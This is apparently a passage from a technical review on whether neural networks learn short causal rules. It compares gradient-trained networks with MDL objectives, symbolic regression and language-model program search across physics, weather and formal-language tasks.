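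More data helped much less with hard contact. Increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 rolls cut the gap between test and training error more than a hundredfold on the two softer floors, but less than tenfold on the hard one. When the networks predicted 50 steps in a row, those trained on 5,000 rolls with hard contact did worse than those trained on 50 rolls with soft contact.

Parmar and colleagues attribute this partly to the networks' tendency to draw a smooth curve through the data. *Active Tactile Exploration for Rigid Body Pose and Shape Estimation* (2025) explains that when a model instead has a built-in jump, the squared error gives almost no guidance about where to put it. Moving the jump slightly changes no prediction unless it passes a data point, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

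Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, got around this with different variables. Their model learns the distance φ between two surfaces, which changes smoothly as the objects move. The contact force λ then has to satisfy

φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, φλ = 0.

The surfaces can't overlap, and the force between them can only push and acts only when they touch. The jump in velocity follows from these conditions. With 60 seconds of real data, the model predicted realistic impacts, but its designers had supplied the conditions, the cube's mass and all the other forces.

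Such help is not always necessary. *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics* (Allen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) used general-purpose networks that represent a scene as connected points and contain no assumptions about contact. After training on only 8 to 16 real cube tosses, these networks predicted new tosses more accurately than highly engineered simulators. Gradient descent can therefore learn to predict rigid contact, and the right architecture can make up for much of the difficulty. The comparison doesn't show that the networks found the exact law, since the simulators also simplify real contact.

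### Switches and logic

Thresholds in biology range from gentle to abrupt. Many genes respond to the concentration x of a regulating protein roughly as

xⁿ / (1 + xⁿ).

For n = 1, the response rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum as x increases 81-fold. For n = 4, a threefold increase is enough, and for very large n the curve is almost a step. The formula stays about the same length as n increases. The cube experiments suggest that steep switches take more data to learn, but this is a guess by analogy.

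Digital logic has no smooth version, since a bit has no intermediate values. Lin and colleagues mention cryptography as an exception to their argument because it is designed to produce patterns that look random. Error-checking codes are another exception, since many of them append the parity of a block of data. The circuits that run these operations are physical systems whose voltages change continuously under local laws. The argument from physics may apply to the voltages, but that doesn't help a learner that sees only the input and output bits.

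### Phase transitions

A magnet loses its magnetisation m when its temperature T rises past a critical value T_c. In the simplest theory, the magnet settles where its free energy is lowest, and near T_c the free energy is

F(T, m) = a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴,

with positive constants a and b. Above T_c the minimum is at m = 0. Below T_c there are two minima, at m = ±√(a(T_c − T)/2b). The free energy is a smooth polynomial, but the magnetisation derived from it changes abruptly in slope at T_c.

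In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained several kinds of model on one side of a transition and tested them on the other. The models predicted the smooth quantity, and Wei and colleagues used the predictions to calculate where the transition occurs. The prediction errors below are mean squared errors as a share of the variation in the true values.

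| System | Prediction error, polynomial | Prediction error, network | Error in transition point, polynomial | Error in transition point, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 4.8% | 20% | 4.7% | 15.7% |
| Mixture of two liquids | 0.14% | 32% | 3.7% | 34.2% |
| Electron in a vibrating crystal | 0.33% | 30% | 0.7% | 14.9% |
| Superconductor (real measurements) | 3.8% | 11% | – | – |
| Fluid heated from below | 3.2% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 10.8% |

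The networks fitted the training side almost perfectly. They gave the best predictions only for the heated fluid, where the correct temperature profile beyond the transition stops depending on the strength of the heating. A tanh network's output levels off outside its training data by default, which was nearly right here. Four other neural designs, including some with physical constraints, also failed to predict the unseen phase.

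Jumps can't explain these failures, since the target was smooth. For the magnet, the target was a low-degree polynomial of the kind Lin and colleagues describe, and it was hard to extrapolate even though it is easy to represent. The polynomial models had an advantage because Wei and colleagues had physical reasons to expect low-degree approximations to work.

### Fine detail in weather and turbulence

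The equations of fluid flow are short, and Lin and colleagues count them among the low-degree laws. Yet neural models of weather and turbulence often lose fine detail. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) and *Lazy Diffusion* (2025) attribute this to spectral bias, but the usual training loss would cause some smoothing even in a perfect learner.

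Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show why. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the truth. The mean squared error is then

σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the best forecast has half the true amplitude and a quarter of the energy. Small weather features become unpredictable first, so they fade first.

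Subich and colleagues then retrained GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, with a loss that scores amplitude separately. Its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. The first is the scale at which the old model had lost a quarter of the energy, and the second is the scale at which the new model began to have too much energy.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten weather models. By day 5, the seven trained on squared error had less than half the true energy at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 this was true even at about 1,300 km. The three trained with other losses kept their fine-scale energy. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) found a similar difference in one-day forecasts. At the finest scale, two deterministic models kept 24% and 47% of the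 energy, while a generative model kept 96%.

The loss probably doesn't fully explain the deficit, although Garg and colleagues conclude that it is the cause and the architecture is not. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) found that FuXi, one of the seven models in Garg and colleagues' study, adds too much fine-scale energy in long forecasts, and *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) found both smoothing and spurious noise in the same forecasts. Subich and colleagues also observed that networks learn to damp fine scales before they learn to predict them, so the order of learning seems to contribute to the deficit.

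A model can also have the right amount of energy at each scale but transfer it between scales incorrectly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that each produce a set of possible forecasts. The three purely learned models had realistic energy levels but did not reproduce the expected transfer from small scales to large ones. NeuralGCM, which combines learned parts with a conventional solver for large-scale flow, did reproduce it, though with too little energy at intermediate scales. All the forecasts started from the same date, so this evidence is preliminary.

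Errors in fine detail can feed back into a turbulence forecast. Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, trained a network to advance a three-dimensional flow by one short step. Its error at the smallest scales reached 304% of the signal. The true flow shrinks a small-scale disturbance to 42% of its size in one step, but the network enlarged it to 104%. When the network ran on its own output, it typically failed after 21 steps, much sooner than the flow's natural chaos would explain.

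Dai and colleagues then added training examples that started from slightly wrong states, such as those the network itself produced, and used an exact solver to compute what should follow. This raised the typical time to failure to 721 steps, whereas the same amount of new data from ordinary simulations raised it only to 47. Both sets of examples followed the same one-step law, so with ordinary data the network could learn a different map that agreed with the law only on the states a real flow visits. Dai and colleagues did not design the extra examples to correct the fine-scale error itself, and they warn that a late failure doesn't prove that a simulation is accurate.

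### Which short mechanisms are also smooth?

| Mechanism | Smooth? | Evidence about learning |
|---|---|---|
| One step of a low-degree law, in suitable variables | Yes | Good fits within the data, frequent failures outside |
| Many steps of a chaotic law | No | Calculation for the logistic map; experiments with cellular automata, a discrete counterpart |
| Rigid contact | Not in positions and velocities, but distances are | Stiffness raises error and data needs; some architectures cope |
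| Biological switches | Depends on steepness | Indirect |
| Parity and encryption | No | Proofs and experiments for parity; an unproved assumption for encryption |

All of these can have short programs. The first row contains much of textbook physics, which is the best support for Lin and colleagues.

We don't know how typical that row is of causal mechanisms in general, because all the evidence comes from examples that researchers chose. Lin and colleagues drew mainly on fundamental and statistical physics, while Parmar and colleagues picked a system with a known difficulty. A random sample of mechanisms would not be enough to settle this, since someone would still have to choose the time step and the variables. Counting textbook equations would probably overstate how common smooth mechanisms are, because physicists have spent centuries finding variables that make their laws simple, while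 a network usually starts from whatever the instruments recorded.

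## What happens when a network is trained to have a short description?

Ordinary training minimises error, so networks may miss short rules simply because it doesn't reward short descriptions. The obvious remedy is to add the network's description length to the quantity that training minimises. This can fail if the objective gives its best score to a network other than the short, correct one, or if the optimiser never reaches the network with the best score.

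Researchers can tell these faults apart on tasks with a known perfect network by comparing its score with the scores of the networks that training finds. If a flawed network scores better, the objective is at fault, and if the perfect network scores better than every network found, the optimiser is at fault.

### Small weights and short weights

The usual way to keep a network simple is to penalise large weights. Training then minimises the error plus λ times a penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares.

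But a small weight can take many bits to write down. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234, which are 1/10 and 1117/50,000 as fractions. The paper's encoding writes a weight as a sign bit, a numerator and a denominator. It writes each of these two numbers in binary, after a string of 1s, one for each binary digit, and a 0 to end the string.

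| Weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Length in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 bits |
| 0.02234 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 57 bits |
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 bits |

In principle, one small weight with enough decimal places could store the whole training set, and L1 and L2 regularisation would hardly penalise it. The MDL objective penalises every digit, as well as the network's units and connections.

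The difference matters less if every weight has the same limited precision, because then no single weight can hold much information. Musat's theorem, which links small total weight size to short programs, assumes this limited precision. Musat also proves that, as tasks grow more complex and with a suitable λ, the network with the lowest penalised error compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code based on Kolmogorov complexity. Both results concern only the best possible weights of looped networks.

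Another option is to change the penalty. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the network's output depends on it:

R = Σ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖.

Jacot proves that, for networks with residual connections and a broad class of hard functions, minimising a more complicated version of R leads to a logic circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest possible. This version of R is hard to differentiate, which makes it impractical for gradient descent. Circuit size also differs from program length, because a circuit, like a feedforward network, lacks the loop that keeps a program for parity short.

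### A counter that training misses

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested the objectives on the language aⁿbⁿ, one of the simplest that involve counting. Each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next, so once the b's begin, it should be able to predict exactly when the string will end.

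They hand-set the weights of a small LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from each step to the next. One number in its memory goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b, and the network is correct for any n.

Lan and colleagues then trained networks of the same design under 3,360 combinations of settings, with L1, L2 or no penalty. The network that did best on held-out strings had been trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It was correct up to n = 72, then failed, apparently because its count leaked slightly. Its accuracy on strings up to n = 1,500 was 77.3%.

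The two networks fit the training data almost equally well, so which one scores better depends on the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the lowest L1 score in the neighbourhood of the hand-built network was 250, against 17 near the trained one. Under L2 the scores were 37,200 and 42. The hand-built network does badly under both because it needs weights of 127 and more to hold the gates around its memory fully open or shut, so that the count doesn't leak. Those weights have short descriptions, and under MDL the hand-built network scored better, with 3,920 against 5,880 for the trained one.

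L1 and L2 are therefore the wrong objectives for this network, though the comparison somewhat favors MDL. Gradient descent produces weights with many decimal places. Lan and colleagues rounded these to fractions with denominators of up to 1,000, but they didn't look for a shorter network that behaves like the trained one. They also found that the hand-built network had the lowest MDL score among nearby weight settings, which was nearly inevitable because almost any small change turns a whole number into a long fraction.

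### Starting from perfect networks

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, matched brackets of one kind (Dyck-1) or two kinds (Dyck-2), nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each, they started from a recurrent network that gives every next symbol exactly the right probability. They built only the last two networks by hand. Three came from earlier work on MDL, and an MDL search had produced the one for Dyck-1, so it is unsurprising that MDL kept several of them.

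This description length has no usable slope, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 makes the weight's description jump from 13 bits to 51. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score better. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to two days.

The table gives the results for the two bracket languages. Excess error is the percentage by which the network's loss on a complete set of short strings exceeds the theoretical minimum.

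| Penalty | Dyck-1, bits for the network | Dyck-1, excess error | Dyck-2, bits for the network | Dyck-2, excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 113 | 0% | 579 | 0% |
| MDL | 113 | 0.1% | 327 | 2.0% |
| L1 | 753 | 7.5% | 1,629 | 16.1% |
| L2 | 1,140 | 10.7% | 2,248 | 21.3% |
| None, with a cap on size | 353 | 15.1% | 1,757 | 12.5% |

In both languages, the searches without MDL ended with networks that fit the training strings better than the perfect network does, but fit the test strings worse. These searches overfit even though their starting population already included the perfect network.

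MDL makes errors too. Its Dyck-2 network is 252 bits shorter than the perfect one but needs about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so it resembles the crude rule Alice sends when she has few labels. If those 9 bits grew in proportion to the data, the perfect network would give the shorter total description with about 29 times as many strings. MDL also shortened the two hand-built networks, from 967 bits to 431 for the sums and from 870 to 414 for English. The shorter English network had an excess error of 2.0% and gave zero probability to at least one valid continuation.

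The differences were smaller when the genetic algorithm could change only weights. Every method stayed within 0.2% of the minimum on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. On the English fragment, MDL exceeded the minimum by 0.8%, L1 by 12.7% and L2 by 39.3%.

Abudy and colleagues could test gradient descent only without MDL, and only on the three languages whose perfect networks can use smooth enough activation functions. All the networks moved away from their starting weights and got worse, but often by very little. For Dyck-1, the excess error rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2.

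This is weaker evidence than the genetic searches. With L1 and L2 penalties, the error on the training strings rose too, so these networks were not overfitting. Only one penalty strength was tried, and it was probably too high. Without a penalty, the weights of the Dyck-1 network grew from 148 to 4,876 bits while its predictions hardly changed. Most of those extra bits describe decimal places that don't matter, so this code can greatly overstate the complexity of what a network trained by gradient descent computes.

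### A description length with a slope

To find out whether the optimiser is also at fault, one needs a description length that gradient descent can minimise. Shaw and colleagues constructed one for transformers. In their objective, most weights have a bell curve of possible values instead of a single value, and training adjusts the curve's centre and width. Let β be the resulting distribution over weights, and α a reference distribution that sender and receiver share. The objective is

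KL(β ‖ α) + E[−log₂ p(Y | X)].

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to specify the weights as precisely as β does. A weight that can vary as freely as α allows adds no bits to this term. The second term is the number of bits needed for the labels Y given the inputs X, averaged over weights drawn from β.

The reference distribution α is a mixture of several bell curves, and training adjusts it as well. If the weights all lie close to −1 or 1, and α has two equally high, narrow peaks there, each weight takes one bit to describe. Weights that cluster around a few values therefore have short descriptions, whether or not those values are small. A penalty like L2 corresponds to a single fixed bell curve around zero, under which a weight that stores one bit of a program takes more than one bit to describe.

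Shaw and colleagues proved that objectives of this type can be asymptotically optimal. For sufficiently large transformers, the lowest value the objective can reach is then at most a constant above

min over f of [K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f)],

which is the best two-part code when the price of a rule is its Kolmogorov complexity. The constant is the same for every dataset. In the proof, a fixed set of weights makes the transformer simulate a universal computer, and the program sits in extra tokens in front of the input, at a cost of one bit each. The layers share their weights, so a longer computation needs no longer description.

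The guarantee means that, given enough data and a large enough network, minimizing the objective can exploit any computable regularity. On a small task, though, the constant can be larger than everything else in the formula. The guarantee also covers only the objective's lowest possible value, not whether training reaches it.

### Parity on longer strings

Shaw and colleagues trained 42-layer transformers to compute the parity of all the bits in a string. They trained the networks on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits, then tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. Every network in the table below got all the training strings right, so the difficulty here was learning a rule that also worked on longer strings, not the vanishing gradient signal that makes parity over many hidden bits hard to learn.

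They also used a compiler to turn a short program into transformer weights. The network reads one bit per layer and flips its answer whenever that bit is 1.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

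The objective passes this test, since it scores the correct network about 3,200 times better than the one training found. The optimiser fails badly, because the trained network's description is 28 times as long as the roughly 100,000 bits needed to send all 100,000 labels one by one, without any rule. The result in the table comes from Adam. Plain SGD found weights with a slightly shorter description, 2.4 million bits, but the network didn't fit the training data and was no better than chance on longer strings.

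To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network to copy four bits. The hand-set solution took 99 bits in total, while the best trained one took 337. In the trained network, the reference distribution had collapsed into one broad peak, though the hand-set solution needs several narrow ones. This may be because narrow peaks save bits only once the weights cluster, and little pushes the weights to cluster until there are peaks. Shaw and colleagues offer the collapse as one possible cause, but did not show that it also explains the failure on parity.

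Exact solutions may also be hard to find because they take up so little of the space of weights. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated the share of weight settings that make a one-layer transformer correct on every input of length n. They then trained such networks on strings of up to 51 bits and tested them at ten times that length.

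| Task | Share of exact solutions as n grows | Accuracy at ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first bit | Constant | 100% |
| Majority vote | Falls as 1/(n log n) | 83% |
| Return the bit at a given position | Falls as 1/n³ | 60% |
| The same, with a modified network | Falls as 1/n | 85% |

All of these tasks have one-line programs. The modified network shows that a change in architecture can make an exact solution easier to reach without simplifying the task. But the share doesn't fully predict accuracy. With a different way of marking positions, the share for majority falls much faster, as 1/(n³ log n), but accuracy was 87.5%. For parity, the share is zero once the string's length exceeds the hidden layer's width by more than one, so these one-layer results can't directly explain the failure of a 42-layer network.

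### Beyond small tasks

These experiments show that each fault can occur, but they don't measure how often it occurs in large networks. Shaw and colleagues point out that their guarantee is most likely to matter for large models and complex data, whereas the parity experiment used a small model and simple data. A larger network might make short solutions easier to reach, as extra width did in the Game of Life, or it might only add more ways to memorise. Abudy and colleagues expect MDL to help transformers too, but they tested only small recurrent networks on languages with exact rules. In natural text, the correct rule may take far more bits to describe than it saves in encoding the data.

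On a harder task, gradient descent has had some success with a description-length objective. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, trained a new network from random weights on each puzzle, with no other data. Their system, CompressARC, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. The paper came third in the ARC Prize paper awards, and the contest's 2026 technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*, stresses that the method uses no search.

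CompressARC, however, minimises only part of the description. Its loss counts the bits for a random input to the network and the bits to correct the output, but not those for the 76,000 weights. Even at one bit each, the weights would take far more bits than a typical puzzle. Much of the knowledge is in the architecture, which Liao and Gu designed using the benchmark's training puzzles. It treats rotated, flipped and recoloured puzzles alike and has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They found that the network could extend patterns over short distances but not long ones, much like the parity networks that failed on longer strings.

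For ordinary image networks, Yang and colleagues measured description length instead of minimising it. They applied prequential coding, which Finzi and colleagues used to estimate epiplexity, to blocks of labels. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the result is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, its correlation with the generalisation error was more than 0.9. Networks with shorter descriptions by this measure therefore tended to do better on new pictures, but the correlation doesn't show whether training a network to shorten its description would improve it.

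## How do symbolic regression and program search compare with networks?

Shaw and colleagues could write down a short network for parity that gradient descent never reached. An alternative to gradient descent is to search formulas or programs directly, starting with the short ones. This favors short answers by design, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length.

### From a table of data to a formula

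Symbolic regression is the kind of formula search that Vafa and colleagues applied to their network's predictions. The user first chooses a grammar, which is the set of variables, constants and operators that a formula may contain. Every formula is a tree, with operators where it branches and variables or constants at the tips. In a grammar with division and powers, Kepler's third law, T = a^1.5 / M^0.5, has seven nodes: one division, two powers, two variables and two exponents.

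Symbolic regression usually measures an expression's complexity by its number of nodes. Some programs have their own scores, so *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) compares programs by counting nodes for all of them.

Symbolic regression then searches for a formula that fits the data. With the four arithmetic operators, two variables and one symbol for constants, there are 25,920 trees with three operators, 1.2 billion with six and 75 trillion with nine, though many represent the same function. Enumeration tries them all in order of size. Genetic programming, the method used by the popular program PySR, keeps a population of formulas, swaps and alters their branches, and selects those that fit best.

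Genetic programming can miss a short formula that enumeration is certain to find. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) compared PySR, which uses genetic programming, with an enumeration program on 40 physics equations. With five samples per variable, enumeration recovered every equation and PySR recovered 96.5% of them. PySR needed 80 samples per variable to recover them all.

The search returns the most accurate formula of each length. These formulas form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, along which a lower error always requires a longer formula. *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression* (2025) points out that the curve doesn't determine which formula to choose. Description length gives a single ranking of the formulas because it measures error and complexity in the same unit.

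*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) scores each formula by the total number of bits needed to encode its symbols, its constants and the data given the formula. If the errors follow a bell curve, reducing the mean squared error to a fraction r of its old value saves (N/2) log₂(1/r) bits on N measurements. An extra term that takes 20 bits to write therefore shortens the total only if it cuts the squared error by more than 24% with 100 measurements, or 2.7% with 1,000. As with Alice's rules, more data justify a longer formula.

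Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, applied this method to the expansion of the universe, gravity in galaxies and the field thought to have driven the universe's earliest expansion. In each case, many formulas scored better than the standard ones. Nobody knows the true formulas, so the result shows that shorter descriptions of the present data exist, but not that any of them is a law.

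### Good fits with the wrong formula

When the true formula is known, most symbolic regression methods fit the data without finding it. *Symbolic regression via MDLformer-guided search* (Yu, Ding et al., 2024) reports that on SRBench, the field's standard benchmark, existing methods explain over 99% of the variation in more than 90% of cases but recover the right formula in only about 20%, even when the data has no noise.

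Yu and colleagues blame the use of error to guide the search. Suppose the target is sin(x²) for x between 0 and 10. The partial formula x² lacks only one symbol, but it fits hardly better than a constant, so a search guided by error discards it. They therefore trained a transformer, MDLformer, on 131 million generated pairs of formulas and datasets to estimate how many symbols the shortest formula for a dataset needs. Their search keeps the partial formulas that seem to need the fewest additional symbols.

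The table gives recovery rates averaged over four noise levels from 0 to 10%. The Strogatz problems describe systems that change over time, and the Feynman problems come from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

| Method | 14 Strogatz problems | 119 Feynman problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by MDLformer | 66.8% | 33.9% |
| AI Feynman 2, which looks for symmetries in the data | 15.3% | 27.2% |
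| GPlearn, genetic programming | 9.2% | 16.9% |
| E2ESR, a transformer that writes the formula outright | 3.8% | 10.4% |

AI Feynman 2 did better than the MDLformer search on the Feynman problems without noise, but its success rate fell sharply on noisy data.

MDLformer is itself a network trained by gradient descent, and its estimates are off by about four symbols for formulas that average 25 symbols. Gradient descent can therefore train a network to estimate the length of the shortest formula that fits a dataset, given millions of examples labelled with that length. Networks that output the formula directly depend heavily on the range of inputs used in training. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested three of these networks on y = x², and the rate at which they recovered the formula fell sharply when the inputs moved away from that range.

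*MorphingNet* (October 2026) presented a network that is a formula. On SRBench's 130 problems with known answers, the network explained more than 99.9% of the variation in 97.0% of cases without noise, 96.3% with 1% noise and 70.1% with 10%. But before a further step to recover the structure, its median formula for noise-free data had 59 operations and 216 constants. At 16 bits each, the constants alone take about 3,500 bits.

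Recovering a law is much harder with few measurements, as the 2025 update of SRBench shows. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 datasets. Half of the datasets came from scientific laws and empirical relations, with between 6 and 236 measurements each. Only one method recovered an established law, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness and period of pulsating stars. In this dataset the law was a straight line, because the data already contained the logarithm of the period.

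For Kepler's third law, they had data on six planets. The formula closest to the law in size and accuracy was

1.98 · tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78.

A short formula found by explicit search can extrapolate as badly as a network. One such formula fits the six planets almost perfectly, but its predictions level off for more distant planets, just as a tanh network's do.

### The grammar decides what is short

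Standardising the data probably contributed to this failure. Aldeia and colleagues had subtracted each column's average and divided by its spread. For planets orbiting one star, the law in its original units is a^1.5, which has three nodes. In standardised units it becomes (c₁a + c₂)^1.5 + c₃, which has nine. The tanh formula has ten, so standardising removed most of the law's advantage in length.

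The choice of operators matters just as much. With a square root and a cube, the full law is √(a³/M) and has five nodes instead of seven. No finite formula can express it using only the four arithmetic operators. The invariance theorem does not apply here, because it covers universal languages, in which a program can define a missing function by adding a fixed number of bits. Most symbolic regression grammars have neither definitions nor loops.

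*Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 129 problems from LLM-SRBench, a benchmark designed to prevent language models from reciting textbook formulas. These problems add invented terms to standard models from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. The researchers changed only the list of candidate terms and kept the same simple search, which adds terms one at a time, up to five. The full library contained powers, exponentials, logarithms, roots, sines and cosines.

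| Candidate terms | Within 1% on nearly all test points in range | Almost exact inside and outside the range | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full library | 77.7% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| A language model's proposals | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Both | 77.3% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| Polynomials only | 27.5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Polynomials and the proposals | 58.1% | 16.7% | 10.1% |

Removing the other functions from the library cut the share of accurate fits by almost two thirds. The language model's proposals recovered much of this loss, but they didn't improve results when the library already had the needed functions. The model used scientific knowledge, since its own score fell from 49.8% to 41.1% when Yao and colleagues hid the variables' names and meanings.

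The table also shows that most of the accurate fits had the wrong form. The figures in the last column are somewhat too low, because a formula counted as right only if a language model judged it right all ten times. But *EvoMO-SR* (2026) also found that better numerical accuracy did not directly imply better recovery of the formula.

Researchers can also shorten the formula for a law by adding variables that already contain some of the physics. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* reports exact recovery of 91.6% of 117 Feynman equations, and attributes this partly to such variables, including combinations that have no physical units.

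Language models now direct many of the searches. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 111 physics formulas rearranged to solve for an unusual variable. The best system in the paper found the right form for 31.5% of them. Without any data, the best model still got 7.2% right, presumably from memory. On the benchmark's problems with invented terms, every method made larger errors outside the training range than inside it.

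Those language models are now far out of date. *AutoSR* (2026) recovered all six rearranged formulas it was tested on in 6 to 17 minutes each, but we can't estimate a general recovery rate from six selected problems. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automatically tuned the instructions and workflow of a team of language-model agents. On the problems with invented terms, the agents' average for fits within 1% was 61.3%, still below the 77.7% from the fixed library, although the two papers' set-ups differ.

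### Programs in order of length

A programming language with loops can express short rules that formulas can't, such as parity for inputs of any length. The simplest way to search its programs is to run them from shortest to longest, stop any that exceeds a time limit, and return the first that gets all the training labels right.

This method needs very little data. There are 2^L programs of L bits, so the expected number that are wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs but still pass m random examples is at most 2^L (1 − ε)ᵐ, which soon becomes tiny as m grows. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give the resulting guarantee. If some program of L bits computes the target, then with confidence 1 − δ the error of the returned program is at most

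[L ln 2 + ln(2L²/δ)] / m.

For L = 40 and 1,000 examples, the error is at most about 4% with 99% confidence. The bound depends on the program's length, not on the number of input bits or how the target correlates with other functions, so it applies to parity just as it does to any other short rule. It assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it gives no guarantee about extrapolation.

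The number of candidates limits program search. There are about 1.1 trillion programs of 40 bits. At a million programs a second, checking them all takes 13 days, and checking all programs of 50 bits takes 36 years. At seven bits per character, 40 bits is less than six characters of text. The Python expression "sum(x)%2", which computes parity, has eight characters, or 56 bits, and searching all strings of that length would take about 2,300 years. A language designed for the task could make the program much shorter, but only because its designer knew what to include.

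### The same examples for programs and networks

Singhal and colleagues avoid the full search by having a language model propose the programs. They show it 100 labelled examples, collect up to five Python programs, and keep the one that does best on another 100. They compared this method with networks on 13 yes-or-no tasks, most of which have short programs. The networks were three language-model designs with one to two billion weights, trained from random initial weights on the same 200 examples.

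The table shows accuracy on new inputs of length 100 for some of the tasks. The language model is GPT-5-Thinking, and "tools" means it could run code while working. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input.

| Task | Best trained network | Language model answers directly, with tools | It proposes programs, no tools | It proposes programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
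| Parity of all bits | 52.2% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of the first half | 50.6% | 88% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 random bits | 51.3% | 79% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Is it a palindrome? | 51.6% | 91% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 58.8% | 62% | 52.9% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0% | 56% | 64.0% | 80.6% |
| Parity based on SHA-256 | 51.0% | 46% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Two hundred examples is very little for such large networks, so Singhal and colleagues also trained a smaller network, with 75 million weights, on 100,000 examples of three of the tasks. It fitted all its training data but stayed near chance on the parity of ten random bits and reached only about 60% accuracy on primes. The guarantee for length-ordered search gives an accuracy of at least 98.5% on the same tasks and data.

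The difference persisted on inputs longer than those used in training. All methods were given only training inputs of length 10. As the test inputs grew to length 100, the networks' accuracy dropped towards 50%, while the proposed programs for finding a pattern and for the parity of three random bits remained exact because they did not depend on the input's length.

The comparison doesn't cover every kind of network. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues showed that suitable starting weights make the parity of all bits learnable. The count of five proposals also doesn't capture the full amount of searching, since a model with tools can test many ideas before it submits one. There are 17 trillion possible sets for the ten random bits, too many to guess, but a model that can run code can use Gaussian elimination to narrow them down almost at once.

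### Where the preference for short code comes from

If a language model proposes a good program with probability p, finding one takes about 1/p proposals. As with a function's volume, this gives the program a code length of log₂(1/p) bits under the model, but here p comes from training on human text and source code.

Program length alone doesn't determine whether GPT-5-Thinking finds the right program. Without tools, it found the program for the parity of all bits but not the one for the parity of the first half, which is only a few characters longer. Adding 47 before the primality test lengthens the program by three characters, yet even with tools the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. The SHA-256 task also has a short program, because Python's standard library contains the function. The labels give no hint of that program, although anyone who proposed it could confirm it at once.

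Gradient descent can instil a useful preference for short programs, as it did in the language model, but it did not do so in the networks above, which were trained on the task's own labels. The difference is largely that the language model's training data included algorithms people had already found and written down. In one record of its reasoning, the model tried rules about digits and remainders on 100-digit numbers, then settled on the Miller–Rabin test, a primality test from the 1970s. It had recognised a known algorithm, which is easier than inventing one.

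A causal mechanism that nobody has described would not have this advantage as a whole, though any familiar parts might still help. The closest case is the invented terms in LLM-SRBench, where the language model added nothing to a library of standard functions.

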